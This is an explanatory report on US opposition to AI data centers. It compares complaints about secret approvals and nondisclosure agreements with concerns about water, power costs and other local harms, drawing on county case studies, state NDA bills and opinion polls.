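# Procedural Grievances and Substantive Risk Concerns in the Public Backlash Against AI

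## What counts as a procedural or a substantive objection

The AI backlash is organized or widespread public opposition to AI companies, products and facilities. In the United States, its most visible target is the data center. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025. That count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, and appears in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Opponents object to how officials decide on these projects (secret talks, late notice, little time to comment) and to the projects' expected effects on water, power bills, farmland and jobs.

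Botetourt County, in the Roanoke Valley of Virginia, has heard both complaints. On June 24, 2025, its board of supervisors met in private for more than an hour, then returned to open session and voted unanimously, without discussion, for "walk-on item number one," an agreement with Helio Capital, Google's developer, for a data center campus. The county administrator presented the project to the public about three hours later, according to press reports collected in the Virginia Coalition for Open Government's *Transparency News, 11/24/26* (2026). On November 23, 2026, a judge declared the vote void under the state's open-meetings law and barred construction under the agreement. The judge wrote that the board's remedy is to hold a proper public hearing, All Virginia News reported in *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote* (2026). The county is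 weighing its options.

Botetourt County residents had been angry about Google's data center for a year when the company held an open house there in June 2026. WSLS's *Botetourt residents continue to demand answers on Google's data center* (2025) covers an earlier board meeting, where Charles Rule complained that the deal "was done in secret" and Danny Goad wanted farmers to know how much water the campus would use. WSLS's *Google hosts Botetourt County open house as supporters, protesters clash* (2026) reports that hundreds of people came to the open house. Outside, one protester objected to deals made "without any public input" and another to heavy water use during a drought. Inside, Google and the county pointed to about 1,000 construction jobs and $18 million the county had already received.

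Would those protesters still have come if the board had published the agreement and held a hearing before it voted? The broader question is whether procedural or substantive complaints drive opposition to AI projects, and how anyone could tell. The answer matters because the two kinds of complaint need different remedies. A new hearing would not protect a farmer's well, and a resident who wanted a say would still lack one if the board only reduced the water contract.

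### Who approves a data center

Companies build the largest new data centers to train and run AI. Google's planned campus in Botetourt would cost at least $3 billion, as JoJack (2026) reported in *Google's Botetourt data center campus may use 8M gallons of water daily*. It would have three buildings with about 921,000 square feet of floor space and three electrical substations. The computers need a lot of electricity, and many data centers use water to cool them.

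No single agency approves a data center in Utah, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), and the same is true in most states. Siting, the choice and approval of a facility's location, starts with local government. Most cities, towns and counties have broad zoning power over data centers on private land, though few of their codes mention data centers explicitly, according to the American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice*. An elected council or county board typically votes on a rezoning, and a zoning board or planning commission often handles special permits. The National Association of Counties' *Informational Primer and County Considerations* (2026) explains that counties also review site plans and sign development agreements, which cover infrastructure and long-term commitments.

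State bodies control other steps. In some states, the utility regulator decides where a large power user may connect to the grid, which can determine where a data center is built. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes that power and a recent West Virginia law that bars counties and towns from limiting data centers "in any way." A project may also need an air permit from an environmental agency, especially if it includes its own power plant. *ICA dismisses two Tucker Co. data center environmental cases* (Dickerson, 2026) covers a dispute over one such permit in West Virginia.

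The public's role differs from one approval to the next, so whether the process was fair has to be judged separately for each decision. Google chose the Botetourt site partly because the county had already zoned it for a compatible industrial use. The vote that the judge voided was on a contract. A resident could think the zoning process was fair and the contract vote was unfair, or the reverse.

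### Procedural grievances and substantive concerns

A procedural grievance is an objection to how officials made a decision: in secret, with late notice, or without giving people voice, meaning a chance to state their view to the decision-maker beforehand. In August 2026, at least 150 people went to the courthouse in Lowndes County, Alabama, to demand that the county commission be open about a planned data center (News From The States, *Lowndes County residents demand transparency in hyperscale data center development*, 2026). Their grievance was mainly procedural. Residents of Hermantown, Minnesota, had a similar grievance when they discovered that state, county, city and utility officials had known about a proposed campus for a year. A realtor who lives across the road from the site said, "The secrecy just drives people crazy" (Levy, *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, 2026).

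A substantive concern is an objection to what a project will do. A rough way to distinguish it from a procedural grievance is to ask what would satisfy the person objecting. Publishing a contract or holding a second hearing can resolve a procedural grievance, even if the company then builds exactly what it planned. A substantive concern remains unless the project or its terms change, or the person decides the harm is smaller than they thought.

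Substantive concerns come in three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

**Local harm** falls on the host community, the people who live where a company builds or proposes a facility. Levy's list includes lost farmland and open space, server noise, diesel generators, falling property values and dry wells. Rebecca Gramdorf, who learned of the Hermantown project from a newspaper, immediately feared for her six-acre vegetable farm. Moving the facility far enough away removes this objection, at least for the people who raised it.

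**Unfair sharing of costs and benefits** is a complaint about who pays and who gains. WSLS's *Google data center wind turbines spark more transparency concerns in Botetourt County* (2026) quotes a Botetourt resident who said the public would pay for infrastructure in a scheme that "privatizes all the profits." Power bills belong here too, because the dispute is about who should pay for the grid. The Botetourt campus needs an estimated $264 million in transmission and substation work. The utility says its other customers will not pay for it, according to Busse's *New details emerge about Botetourt grid upgrades for Google data center* (2026). A resident who believed that assurance could drop this objection and still have the same worries about water.

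**Objections to AI itself** concern what the computers are for. The Brookings commentary calls data centers a "proxy" for public feedback on AI, and names lost jobs and the power of a few companies as the underlying worries. It supports this claim about motive with press coverage, not survey data. The category is still needed, because neither relocating a data center nor offering money would address the objection of someone who thinks AI should not be built at this pace. Some objections are hard to classify. WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount* quotes Zac Landicini, an opponent in New Jersey, as saying that AI data centers "are not essential to life in Vineland." He could mean that the town gets too little in return, or that he sees no need for the product.

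### Complaints that are both at once

The complaint "they hid the water figures" is both a procedural and a substantive objection, and in Botetourt it was true. In December 2025 the regional water authority gave the magazine *Virginia Business* a copy of its agreement with Google with the amount of water blacked out. The founder of a local news site had already sued for the figures and won, but the authority published them only in February 2026, after an appeals court declined to pause the order. The agreement provides for 2 million gallons a day at first and perhaps 8 million later. The authority's largest existing customer, a Coca-Cola bottling plant, uses 260,000 gallons a day, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*. Google's first phase alone could use nearly eight times as much.

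Each half of the complaint could hold without the other. Hiding a figure of 20,000 gallons would have been just as improper, though probably few people would have cared. If the authority had announced 8 million gallons on the first day, nobody could have accused it of hiding anything, but farmers would have had the same worry. Publication did not end the protests, since water was still a leading topic at the open house four months later. This suggests that the size of the figure mattered more than the hiding, but the evidence is weak because residents also still resented the secrecy of the original deal.

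People can also take secrecy as evidence of harm. A Texas landowner named McCallister, whose family has owned its property for about 150 years, told The Texas Tribune that if a nearby project were good for the community, "they would be screaming it from the rooftops." This is a sensible inference, and it means that a nondisclosure agreement (a contract that forbids officials to reveal a developer's plans) can raise perceived risk (how likely and how bad people think a project's harms are). McCallister's worry is about harm, but it comes partly from secrecy, which is a procedural matter.

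Other complaints are both procedural and substantive. The president of the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group suing over a huge data center rezoning in Prince William County, Virginia, criticized the approval as "rushed" and also objected to industry beside the Manassas battlefield. Hoptown Chronicle's *'Starting it off shady.' Residents question NDAs, protections* describes a town hall where people in Boyd County, Kentucky, criticized a lack of openness about water use and environmental protections.

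So people's wording is a poor guide to their motives. The main opposition group in Botetourt calls itself the Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, which sounds purely procedural, but The Roanoke Rambler reports that it formed amid worries about water and electricity.

### What "driven by" means

Saying that procedure or substance drives opposition means that opposition would change if that factor were different. The two questions to ask are whether opposition would fall if the process were fair and the project unchanged, and whether it would fall if the project were harmless and the process unchanged.

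Both questions must be specific before anyone can answer them. "Fair" might mean a hearing the week before the vote or a year of open negotiation. "Harmless" needs a named harm, since a campus that used no water and paid for its own power lines would still train AI. The answer to both questions can also be yes, because some people would accept a project after either change and others only after both.

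To see why this matters, suppose a researcher could test the same proposal in four identical towns, one for each combination of an open or closed process and high or low harm, and then measure the share of residents who support it.

| Support for the project (invented numbers) | High harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed process | 20% | 38% |
| Open process | 26% | 56% |

Opening the process raises support by 6 points when harm is high (from 20 to 26) and by 18 points when harm is low (from 38 to 56). Going from low to high harm lowers support by 18 points under a closed process (from 38 to 20) and by 30 points under an open one (from 56 to 26). The two causes interact, meaning the effect of each depends on the level of the other.

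If the town with a closed process and a harmful project fixes both problems, support rises by 36 points. Opening the process accounts for 6 of those points, or a sixth, if the town does it first, and for 18, or half, if the town reduces the harm first. Neither order is the correct one. Assuming that neither improvement makes anyone withdraw support, at least 12 residents in every 100 would become supporters only if both things changed, and it makes no sense to assign those people to one cause.

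With these numbers, harm always matters at least as much as process, but a small change can reverse that. In the town with a closed process and low harm, opening the process would gain 18 points and raising the harm would lose 18. If the 38% there were 36%, process would have the larger effect in that town (20 points against 16), though harm would still have the larger effect on average across the table. When the two interact, which matters more therefore depends on the project, the starting point and the pair of changes being compared. The interaction in real towns could also run the other way, with a fair hearing mattering most to people who are about to lose.

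### Four causal possibilities

Even a town where everyone complains about secrecy and water could have got there by several routes.

One possibility is that the process causes opposition. People who would have tolerated a data center turn against it because officials shut them out, or because secrecy convinces them that something is wrong with it. Hermantown residents described something like this when they told Levy that they felt betrayed and lied to.

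Another explanation is that people oppose projects because they expect harm, and the process makes little difference. In Matthews, North Carolina, residents had a say in a project that would have funded half the city's budget, and they used it to oppose the project. They filled town meetings and contacted the mayor, who said the messages were "999 to one against." The developers withdrew before a vote.

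Dislike of an outcome can also make the process look unfair. Botetourt County amended its zoning to allow data centers in November 2024 and later pointed out that nobody had dissented. In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for SB334*, a 2026 bill on public hearings, a member of the Transparency Alliance countered that the county had called the amendment "speculative" at the time. The timing doesn't show whether the process came to look unfair only once people disliked what it led to, or whether it was unfair all along and nobody could have known to object until Google's name came out.

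Finally, people opposed on other grounds may use procedure as a tool. Robert Dallas, who brought the Botetourt lawsuit, lives half a mile from the site (Graham, 2026, *Botetourt County suit challenges local government on data center vote*). He has also put adjoining land with the headwaters of a creek under a conservation easement (Graham, 2026, *Judge orders halt to construction on Google data center in Botetourt County*). But his suit had to be about agendas and votes, because a court applying an open-meetings law can void a secret vote but cannot rule on whether a creek is worth more than a data center. A plaintiff who cared only about the creek would have filed much the same papers as one who cared only about open government, so the lawsuit is weak evidence of motive.

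In their pure forms the four possibilities predict different things:

| Possibility | Process made fair, project unchanged | Project made harmless, process unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Process causes opposition | Opposition falls | Opposition stays |
| Expected harm causes opposition | Opposition stays | Opposition falls |
| Dislike of the outcome makes the process look unfair | Opposition stays, and people still call the process unfair | Opposition falls, and so do complaints about the process |
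| Procedure is a tool | Opposition stays, and opponents look for other grounds | Opposition falls, and opponents drop their procedural challenges |

The last two are hard to tell apart from outside because, in both, the procedural complaints depend on objections to the project. They differ in whether people believe their own complaints. People whose dislike of a project has colored their view of the hearing will also call the hearing unfair in an anonymous survey, while people using procedure as a tool may not. All four can occur in one town, and more than one can occur in the same person.

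Part of the experiment may still happen in Botetourt. If the board holds the hearing that the judge described and then approves the same campus, only the process will have changed. A drop in opposition would suggest that residents had objected to the process. Continued opposition would be harder to interpret, because residents may see a hearing held more than a year after the county made its deal as a formality.

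## How data center projects stay out of public view until late

Companies and local governments often settle a data center's site, tax breaks and power supply before residents know the project exists, so a public hearing can change only what is still undecided. Developers and officials deliberately keep some of these arrangements secret. The rest stay out of view because nobody has to disclose them until a company files an application.

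### From site search to permit

The order varies, but a large project usually starts with a search for a site. Developers typically approach a town's economic development office while they are still comparing sites, as Saxena (2026) reported in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* At that stage all the plans can still change, including the choice of town, but residents have very little information. McCallister, the Texas landowner who took secrecy as a bad sign, saw survey markers near his home in 2025 and found nothing about them on county agendas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He searched property records for months and found a power plant permit from a company with the same address as a developer, Black Mountain. In March 2026 he drove 100 miles to a meeting about another Black Mountain project, where the chief executive confirmed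 that the company was exploring a data center near McCallister's land.

The developer then buys the land, or an option to buy it later at an agreed price. The buyer on paper is often a shell company, which holds property or signs documents for a hidden owner. A resident who checks the deeds can see that the land has a new owner but not who it is. Meta negotiated tax breaks in Fort Worth and El Paso as Winner, LLC and Wurldwide, LLC, both registered in Delaware, where companies don't have to disclose their owners. The developer can still walk away, though every purchase makes that more expensive. Crusoe, which is building a huge data center in Abilene, Texas, told state grid officials that it typically begins local outreach only after it has secured land and started arranging contractors and financing.

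Around the same time, the company asks officials to sign NDAs. The AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a guide for governments that want more disclosure, cites research by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby that found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025) reports that eight of 12 Minnesota cities with known proposals had signed one. North Mankato agreed five minutes after a developer emailed. Residents can file a public records request, but they first have to suspect that there is a project to ask about.

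Talks on tax breaks and power supply take place under nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), so only the participants have access to the terms. Texas law lets local governments negotiate such deals in private but requires them to vote in public, and the vote may reveal little. Fort Worth approved its incentives before the public knew that the company was Meta. In 2025, Hood County commissioners backed a property tax waiver for an unnamed company. A city official told them that an NDA prevented her from answering their questions. They unanimously withdrew their support in January 2026 after a public outcry. Information on power is also hard to get because the Texas grid operator treats each project's demand as private.

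Rezoning is often the first step that requires a public vote and the last at which a local government can refuse the whole project. Even then, residents may not know that the project is a data center. Rosemount, Minnesota, approved a development plan and a rezoning for "Project Bigfoot," a Meta data center, without publicly saying that it was a data center. In Farmington, also in Minnesota, the public heard of a project only when an application reached the city council, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. If the land already has suitable zoning, there may be no rezoning vote.

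Where a hearing is required, the government publishes a notice, and residents can speak before the vote. Courts can void an approval over defects in the notice or hearing, as one did with the rezoning in Prince William County. Environmental permits come next. The permitting agency publishes a draft, takes written comments for a fixed period and sometimes holds a hearing. The draft can contain the most detailed figures residents have seen. But the permit sets how much the facility may emit or discharge, and if those amounts are within the rules, the agency has little room to refuse it over neighbors' opposition to the data center.

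### Four projects by date

| Project | Officials knew by | Project became public | Main local decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermantown, Minnesota | September 2024 | About September 2025 | Rezoning vote, October 2025 |
| Boyce, Louisiana | December 2024 (state), January 2026 (local board) | May 2026 | Approval, April 23, 2026 |
| Effingham County, Georgia | About fall 2025 | July 22, 2026 | No public vote before the announcement |
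| Box Elder County, Utah | March 25, 2026 | April 22, 2026 | Approval, May 4, 2026 |

During its year of silence, Hermantown changed its land-use plans, began an environmental review of the site and turned away neighbors who asked whether "Project Loon" was a data center. An environmental group's records request produced emails confirming that it was, and documents showing the project's full extent emerged only days before the rezoning vote, as Levy reported. Hundreds of people rallied before the October council meeting. They told the council that they did not want a data center, and many focused on the secrecy. In December, the developer still had not named the company behind the project. Phillips (2026), a resident, named it as Google in a letter to legislators the following March.

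The NDA also caused personal trouble for the officials who signed it. Annie Harala, who chairs the county board, signed one to learn more about a project that might bring growth to the region. She now says she probably would not sign another, because close friends felt she had hidden something from them.

A local board in Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in central Louisiana, approved a $3.6 billion data center campus before the state announced it. The board voted at a public meeting with little discussion, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Residents had heard rumors since late 2025, but when they asked questions, officials didn't answer or said the details were confidential. Every board member had signed an NDA with the developer, Applied Digital, and so had at least five state senators. At a town hall in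 June, people asked about water, power and the environment. Officials and the company said an outside study had found the environmental impact negligible, and the crowd booed when they admitted they would not release the study.

In nearby West Feliciana Parish, parish president Kenny Havard declined to use NDAs for a $10 billion data center, and the parish posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. This openness removed the complaint about secrecy, but residents still worry about water, power, noise and the tax incentives. It may have made some people more willing to accept the project, but finding out would require counting opponents in both parishes.

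Effingham County held no vote that residents could attend before OpenAI announced a $20 billion data center there. The company chose the site partly because the county already had the zoning in place. The evening after the announcement, nearly 1,000 people came to what the company had planned as a listening session. "It's a done deal," an OpenAI vice president told The Current GA (2026). People complained about the environment and electricity costs, and the outlet's reporter judged that just as many were angry about the secret negotiations. That is one reporter's impression of a loud room, but it fits the mix of complaints in Botetourt.

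### Twelve days' notice in Utah, three in Mississippi

In Box Elder County, even the county commissioners found out late. The Stratos Project, a data center development on 40,000 acres north of the Great Salt Lake, came from the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body. Commissioner Lee Perry told KUER (2026) that the three commissioners were the last to know. They learned the details in meetings with the authority on March 25 and 26. FOX 13 News found no public notice or minutes for those meetings.

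The commissioners first discussed the project in public on April 22, according to a timeline by FOX 13 News. They postponed their decision by a week, saying they had not had enough time to review it. By the time they voted on May 4, the public had had 12 days to consider the project, compared with 40 for the commissioners. TownLift (2026) interpreted the delay as a sign that the county wanted public input and answers before proceeding. At the final meeting, however, a commissioner told residents that the comment period had passed and that they could leave their thoughts on a website, as a recording in WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center* shows. Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* (2026) reports that after half an hour of shouting and discussion, the commissioners moved to a private room, where they broadcast the rest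 of the meeting and approved the project.

County officials voted on the Stratos Project before anyone had drafted a full environmental assessment, according to Salt Lake Magazine. The state defends the process by pointing to later steps. The Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* promises a 30-day comment period on a draft air permit, and a hearing if anyone requests one. That comment period is more than twice as long as the one residents had on whether the county should approve the project.

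A comment period of normal length can also come too late, when a data center is already running. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Memphis data center in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines for which it had not applied for a permit. Fortune (2025) reported that local officials said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days, while the Southern Environmental Law Center said no such exemption existed. Federal rules required a 30-day comment period before the permit hearing, according to the Tri-State Defender. The county health department opened comments in April 2025 and later approved 15 permanent turbines, the Memphis Flyer reported.

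xAI then sought a permit for 41 turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, complained that it had received three business days' notice of the permit board's meeting, which was on Election Day. The meeting place was nearly three hours away from the affected communities, and board members had received a 1,600-page document of public objections only days earlier, according to the NAACP. The board approved the permit three weeks after the comment period closed. The NAACP has opposed the turbines throughout, so its view that regulators were "rubber-stamping" the permit is a partisan one, but the dates do not depend on it.

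### Why developers ask for confidentiality

The simplest reason for secrecy is land prices. A Visa executive said at an industry event, covered in Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*, that sellers raise the price sharply once they know a data center is coming. Secrecy saves the developer money that would otherwise have gone to a local landowner. Once the developer controls the land, the price can't rise, so this reason no longer applies.

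Companies also want to protect their technology. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the main trade group, says that methods of cooling and saving electricity give a company its advantage over rivals. Havard thinks that NDAs may be justified for proprietary information, but not for land sales and tax incentives that affect citizens. A contract based on that distinction could protect the design of a cooling system while leaving total water use public. Louisiana's standard NDAs instead cover any technical, financial or business information about the company, including its name, according to Type Investigations (2026).

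Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gives securities law as his company's main reason for using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). A planned campus can be "material non-public information," meaning unpublished news that would matter to investors. An official who traded on it, or tipped off someone who did, could break insider trading rules without realizing it. The risk is real, but a public announcement removes it as well as an NDA does, because the news is then no longer inside information. Securities law therefore explains why a company would not tell a few officials informally, but not why the public should wait until after the vote. Microsoft, which is also publicly traded, bought land for a data center in Becker, Minnesota, under its own name, though the city did sign an NDA.

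Whether secrecy helps places compete for projects is harder to settle. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, says that a company looking at several states does not want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering. Brandon Shelby, a lawyer who advises Texas cities, says that officials need privacy to get taxpayers the best deal. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, replies that secrecy makes the bidding worse. When Amazon made every city competing for its second headquarters sign an NDA in 2018, he says, offers rose into the billions because no city knew what the others had bid. Shelby and Garofalo could both be right, since a city gains from hiding its own offer but loses when it can't see its rivals' offers. An NDA written by the company tends to hide the city's offer and those of its rivals.

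Bourgeois also argues that NDAs make government more open, because companies will then let more officials into the talks early. In Pine Island, Minnesota, for example, the city administrator said the developer could not discuss the site's future user without an agreement. But the additional officials can't tell their constituents what they learn. A critic quoted by Spotlight PA (2026) said that an official who signs is "suddenly accountable to the corporation and not to the voters." Companies may also be willing to negotiate without an NDA. Some cities have refused to sign one, including Chaska, Minnesota, where the developer CloudHQ kept talking and now has preliminary approval.

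Adrian Shelley, Texas director of the advocacy group Public Citizen, suspects that developers have another motive, which is to delay opposition. He says people are more likely to organize against a project the sooner they know it is a data center, so developers have an incentive to hide that for as long as they can. If he is right, developers expect residents to object to the building itself and not only to the secrecy around it. It would also mean that comparing secret projects with open ones can't easily show whether secrecy causes opposition. Developers would be most secretive about the projects they expect to be unpopular, so those projects would meet more opposition even if nobody minded the secrecy.

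### What late disclosure costs residents

Late disclosure, fair or not, makes a developer's claims hard to check. Applied Digital says that a closed-loop cooling system, which circulates the same coolant repeatedly, will reduce the water its Boyce site needs. That may well be true, but an outsider would need the design figures to test it, and enough time to find an engineer who could read them. In Effingham County, Commissioner Roger Burdette was at first a skeptic who feared noise and a lack of jobs. He changed his mind after OpenAI arranged and paid for a visit by him and other officials to its site in Abilene, which he found quiet and impressive. "You should trust us on this," he told residents, who had no comparable chance to look.

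Officials often lack the figures too. Texas requires large data centers to report their water use to the state's water planning agency, but fewer than a fifth of the 341 facilities responded in 2025. Hood County rejected a developer's concept plan because it did not show where the water would come from, and the developer sued. Secrecy can therefore hurt even a harmless project, because a company that will use little water gets no credit for it from people who can't verify the figure.

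A community can discuss whether it wants a data center at all before a company buys land and negotiates its tax breaks, but afterward the discussion is about terms. OpenAI arrived in Effingham County with an offer of $80 million in community benefits, including sports fields, and commissioners said that no issue remained to hold up the deal. Residents worried about electricity bills could still bargain over who pays for the power, but those who thought the county should not host the project could only sign a petition, look for a legal flaw or vote the commissioners out. One construction worker said he would vote Democratic for the first time in his life.

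Late disclosure can increase the number of procedural complaints without changing why people dislike a project, because it leaves them little to challenge except the process.

Bourgeois says a community that doesn't want data centers should say so in its zoning code before anyone proposes one. Bruce Hamilton, who directs a First Amendment clinic at Tulane University, replied that towns can't legislate in advance against every new industry. Existing zoning can also work against residents. In Effingham County, the county's earlier permission for industry in general helped attract a data center that few people had imagined.

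Opponents who learn of a project late can sometimes still affect it. Hood County withdrew its support for the tax waiver, and Hermantown's project was on hold by January 2026 while opponents challenged the environmental review.

### Laws and promises against NDAs

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills to limit data center NDAs, but by August 21, 2026, only Delaware's had passed a legislature (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). It passed the Senate 20 to 0 and the House 37 to 3 (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). The bill bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep the public from information about data centers able to use 100 megawatts or more (Delaware General Assembly, *Senate Bill 312*, 2026). Any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable," WBOC reported. The first phase of the Boyce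 campus, at 300 megawatts, would exceed the threshold.

Pennsylvania's governor banned nondisclosure agreements for data center projects in August 2026, but only for agencies he oversees. Around the start of October, a state Senate committee advanced a bill that would also cover local governments, according to Leader Publications' *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*. New Jersey's Senate passed its own ban later in October, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026).

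Bans failed in other states. North Dakota's bill had the harshest penalty: a company that signed an NDA with an agency could lose its permits from that agency. Supporters pointed to Harwood, where residents learned of an Applied Digital project six weeks before the company planned to break ground. The governor replied that state records law already prevents officials from signing NDAs, and he and others objected to punishing a company for an official's violation (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). The Senate rejected the bill 32 to 15 two days later (Beach, 2026, *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*).

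An NDA ban failed in Minnesota's Senate on a 32–32 tie in 2025. Grant Hauschild, the senator from Hermantown, voted against it before the city had disclosed its own NDA. One senator who opposes NDAs also voted no because he wanted a ban that did not single out one industry. A new bill had a setback in the House in April 2026, when Representative Scott argued that residents could already find such agreements through records requests and should be "more diligent," according to Civic Media's *After setback in the House, ban on Minnesota NDAs has narrow path* (2026). Hermantown partly supports Scott's point, since a records request exposed the project, but that took a year and an environmental group had to file the request.

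Florida lawmakers dropped a ban on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) from their data center bill before passing it (Local 10, *Florida lawmakers pass bill to regulate tech companies' data centers*, 2026). The law still makes AI data centers pay for their own utilities (Sexton, 2026). Florida therefore addressed a substantive concern about utility costs but not the procedural grievance about NDAs.

In Pima County, Arizona, officials may sign an NDA, but it expires 90 days before any county body votes, and the county must then disclose all the details. Under this rule, a developer can still compare sites and buy land confidentially, but Box Elder's residents would have had 90 days' notice instead of 12. Tucson requires all project documents to be public 90 days before any public meeting. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, has told its officials and employees not to sign NDAs on matters of public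 interest or taxpayer money.

Some companies have also pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, Amazon did in October, and OpenAI followed in the week of the November midterms, with an exception for narrow kinds of business information. These pledges do not always bind a company's partners. Saxena reported that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. A ban on NDAs also does not prevent a developer from buying land through a shell company, or a state authority from waiting until 40 days before the vote to tell a county about a project.

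There is little evidence yet of what the restrictions have changed, because the state measures date from the summer of 2026 at the earliest and several are still bills. The best sign so far is a developer's account of its own success. DBT Data's chief executive says that by promising to share detailed plans before filing them, his company won support in a community that had rejected five earlier projects over their secrecy. Residents who see plans that early can also get them changed, so the community may have ended up with a better project as well as a more open process.

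## What opponents of data centers say they object to

Americans who oppose data centers mostly tell pollsters that they object to the buildings' water and electricity use, pollution and effect on household bills. Complaints about secrecy and late notice are easier to find in records of disputes, though water and power are usually the main complaints there too. Some of this difference comes from research methods, because several of the best-known studies had no category for procedural grievances.

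### What people tell pollsters

Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults in March 2026 and asked whether they would favor or oppose a data center in their area to support AI. According to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% opposed one, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

Other pollsters got lower figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts opposition at 49% in a survey that also ended in March, and at 61% in one from June and July. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, found 34% opposed to a data center near their home and 38% in favor, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). If the choice of pollster and question can change the measured level of opposition this much, it can probably also change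 the reasons people give.

In April, Gallup asked about reasons in a separate web survey of 2,054 members of its standing panel (Bonifield, 2026, *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards*). People answered in their own words, and Gallup sorted the answers into categories. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) and Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* list the other main categories. The shares add up to well over 100% because one person could give several reasons.

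Gallup's report mentions no category for secrecy, late notice or distrust of officials. The only distrust it mentions is distrust of AI. The full tables from Gallup (2026) cover only the March telephone questions, so they can't rule out a small procedural category. If 71% of the April panel also opposed a local data center, about 1,460 opponents gave reasons, and 3% of them would be only 44 people. But a complaint as common as pollution, at 16%, would almost certainly have appeared in the report.

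Other polls gave people a fixed list. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) covers a January survey of 8,512 adults, who rated the effect of data centers on five things. More people thought the effect was mostly bad than mostly good for the environment (39% to 4%), home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life of people nearby (30% to 6%). The reverse was true for local jobs (25% good, 15% bad) and local tax revenue (23% good, 12% bad). All five are outcomes, and Pew didn't ask whether people supported or opposed data centers, or what they thought of the way officials approve them.

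Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a survey that came closer to asking people for their reasons. In May, Verasight, a survey company, asked 1,000 adults to imagine deciding whether to support a data center in their community, and to tick everything they would think about. The list had seven considerations, none about the process, and a "none of these" option. The table compares Verasight's list with the answers that data center opponents volunteered to Gallup.

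| Concern | Opponents who raised it in their own words (Gallup) | Adults who ticked it on a list (Verasight) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of water, energy, land and other resources | 50% | Not offered |
| Local quality of life | 22% | Not offered |
| Bills and living costs | 20% | 58.8% (energy or water prices) |
| Pollution | 16% | 50.4% (negative environmental effects) |
| General dislike or distrust of AI | 14% | 36.5% (AI changing society for the worse) |
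| Specific worries such as misuse and privacy | 13% | Not offered |
| AI replacing workers | 12% | 43.7% (job losses from AI or automation) |
| Secrecy, notice or a chance to be heard | None reported | Not offered |

Where the two surveys cover roughly the same worry, about three times as many people ticked it on a list as volunteered it. This ratio is rough because the questions differ. The list's true effect may be larger, since Verasight's sample included supporters of data centers, who would presumably tick fewer objections than opponents would. A list reminds people of concerns they wouldn't have thought to mention. Many people would probably also have ticked an option such as "officials negotiated in secret", but the questionnaire didn't offer one, so its absence from the results isn't evidence that the public doesn't care about secrecy.

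Verasight's list had no procedural option, and only 8.9% of its sample chose "none of these." At face value, process could therefore be the sole consideration for at most 9% of respondents. The figure doesn't show how many would have ticked a procedural option alongside water prices or pollution.

None of the five fixed factors in the survey for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* was procedural either. When people explained their views in their own words, opponents most often used "water," "resources" and "environment."

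### What people say at local meetings

People at public meetings are usually discussing a real project or a rule that would apply to one. In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and found 1,707 meetings where people discussed data centers. They split the relevant parts into about 10,000 blocks of ten sentences and coded 128 blocks by hand for topic, speaker and tone. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then coded the rest using the hand-coded blocks as examples.

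Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities each came up in roughly 25% to 40% of the discussions. Jobs and taxes came up in 20% to 30%, and noise and traffic in 10% to 15%. These figures include all mentions, not just objections, so an engineer explaining where a sewer line will go is counted too. Speakers were most negative about air quality and noise, and most positive about economic development.

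Negative discussion of data centers exceeded positive discussion by about 60 percentage points when members of the public did more than three quarters of the talking, but positive discussion was ahead by nearly 25 points when only officials spoke.

The coding is reasonably reliable for this purpose. The model's coding matched the hand coding 75% of the time on infrastructure and 97% on noise and traffic, and it coded only three of 50 negative blocks as positive. But Rauh and colleagues tested the model on the same 128 blocks they had given it as examples, so it may have been less accurate on the others.

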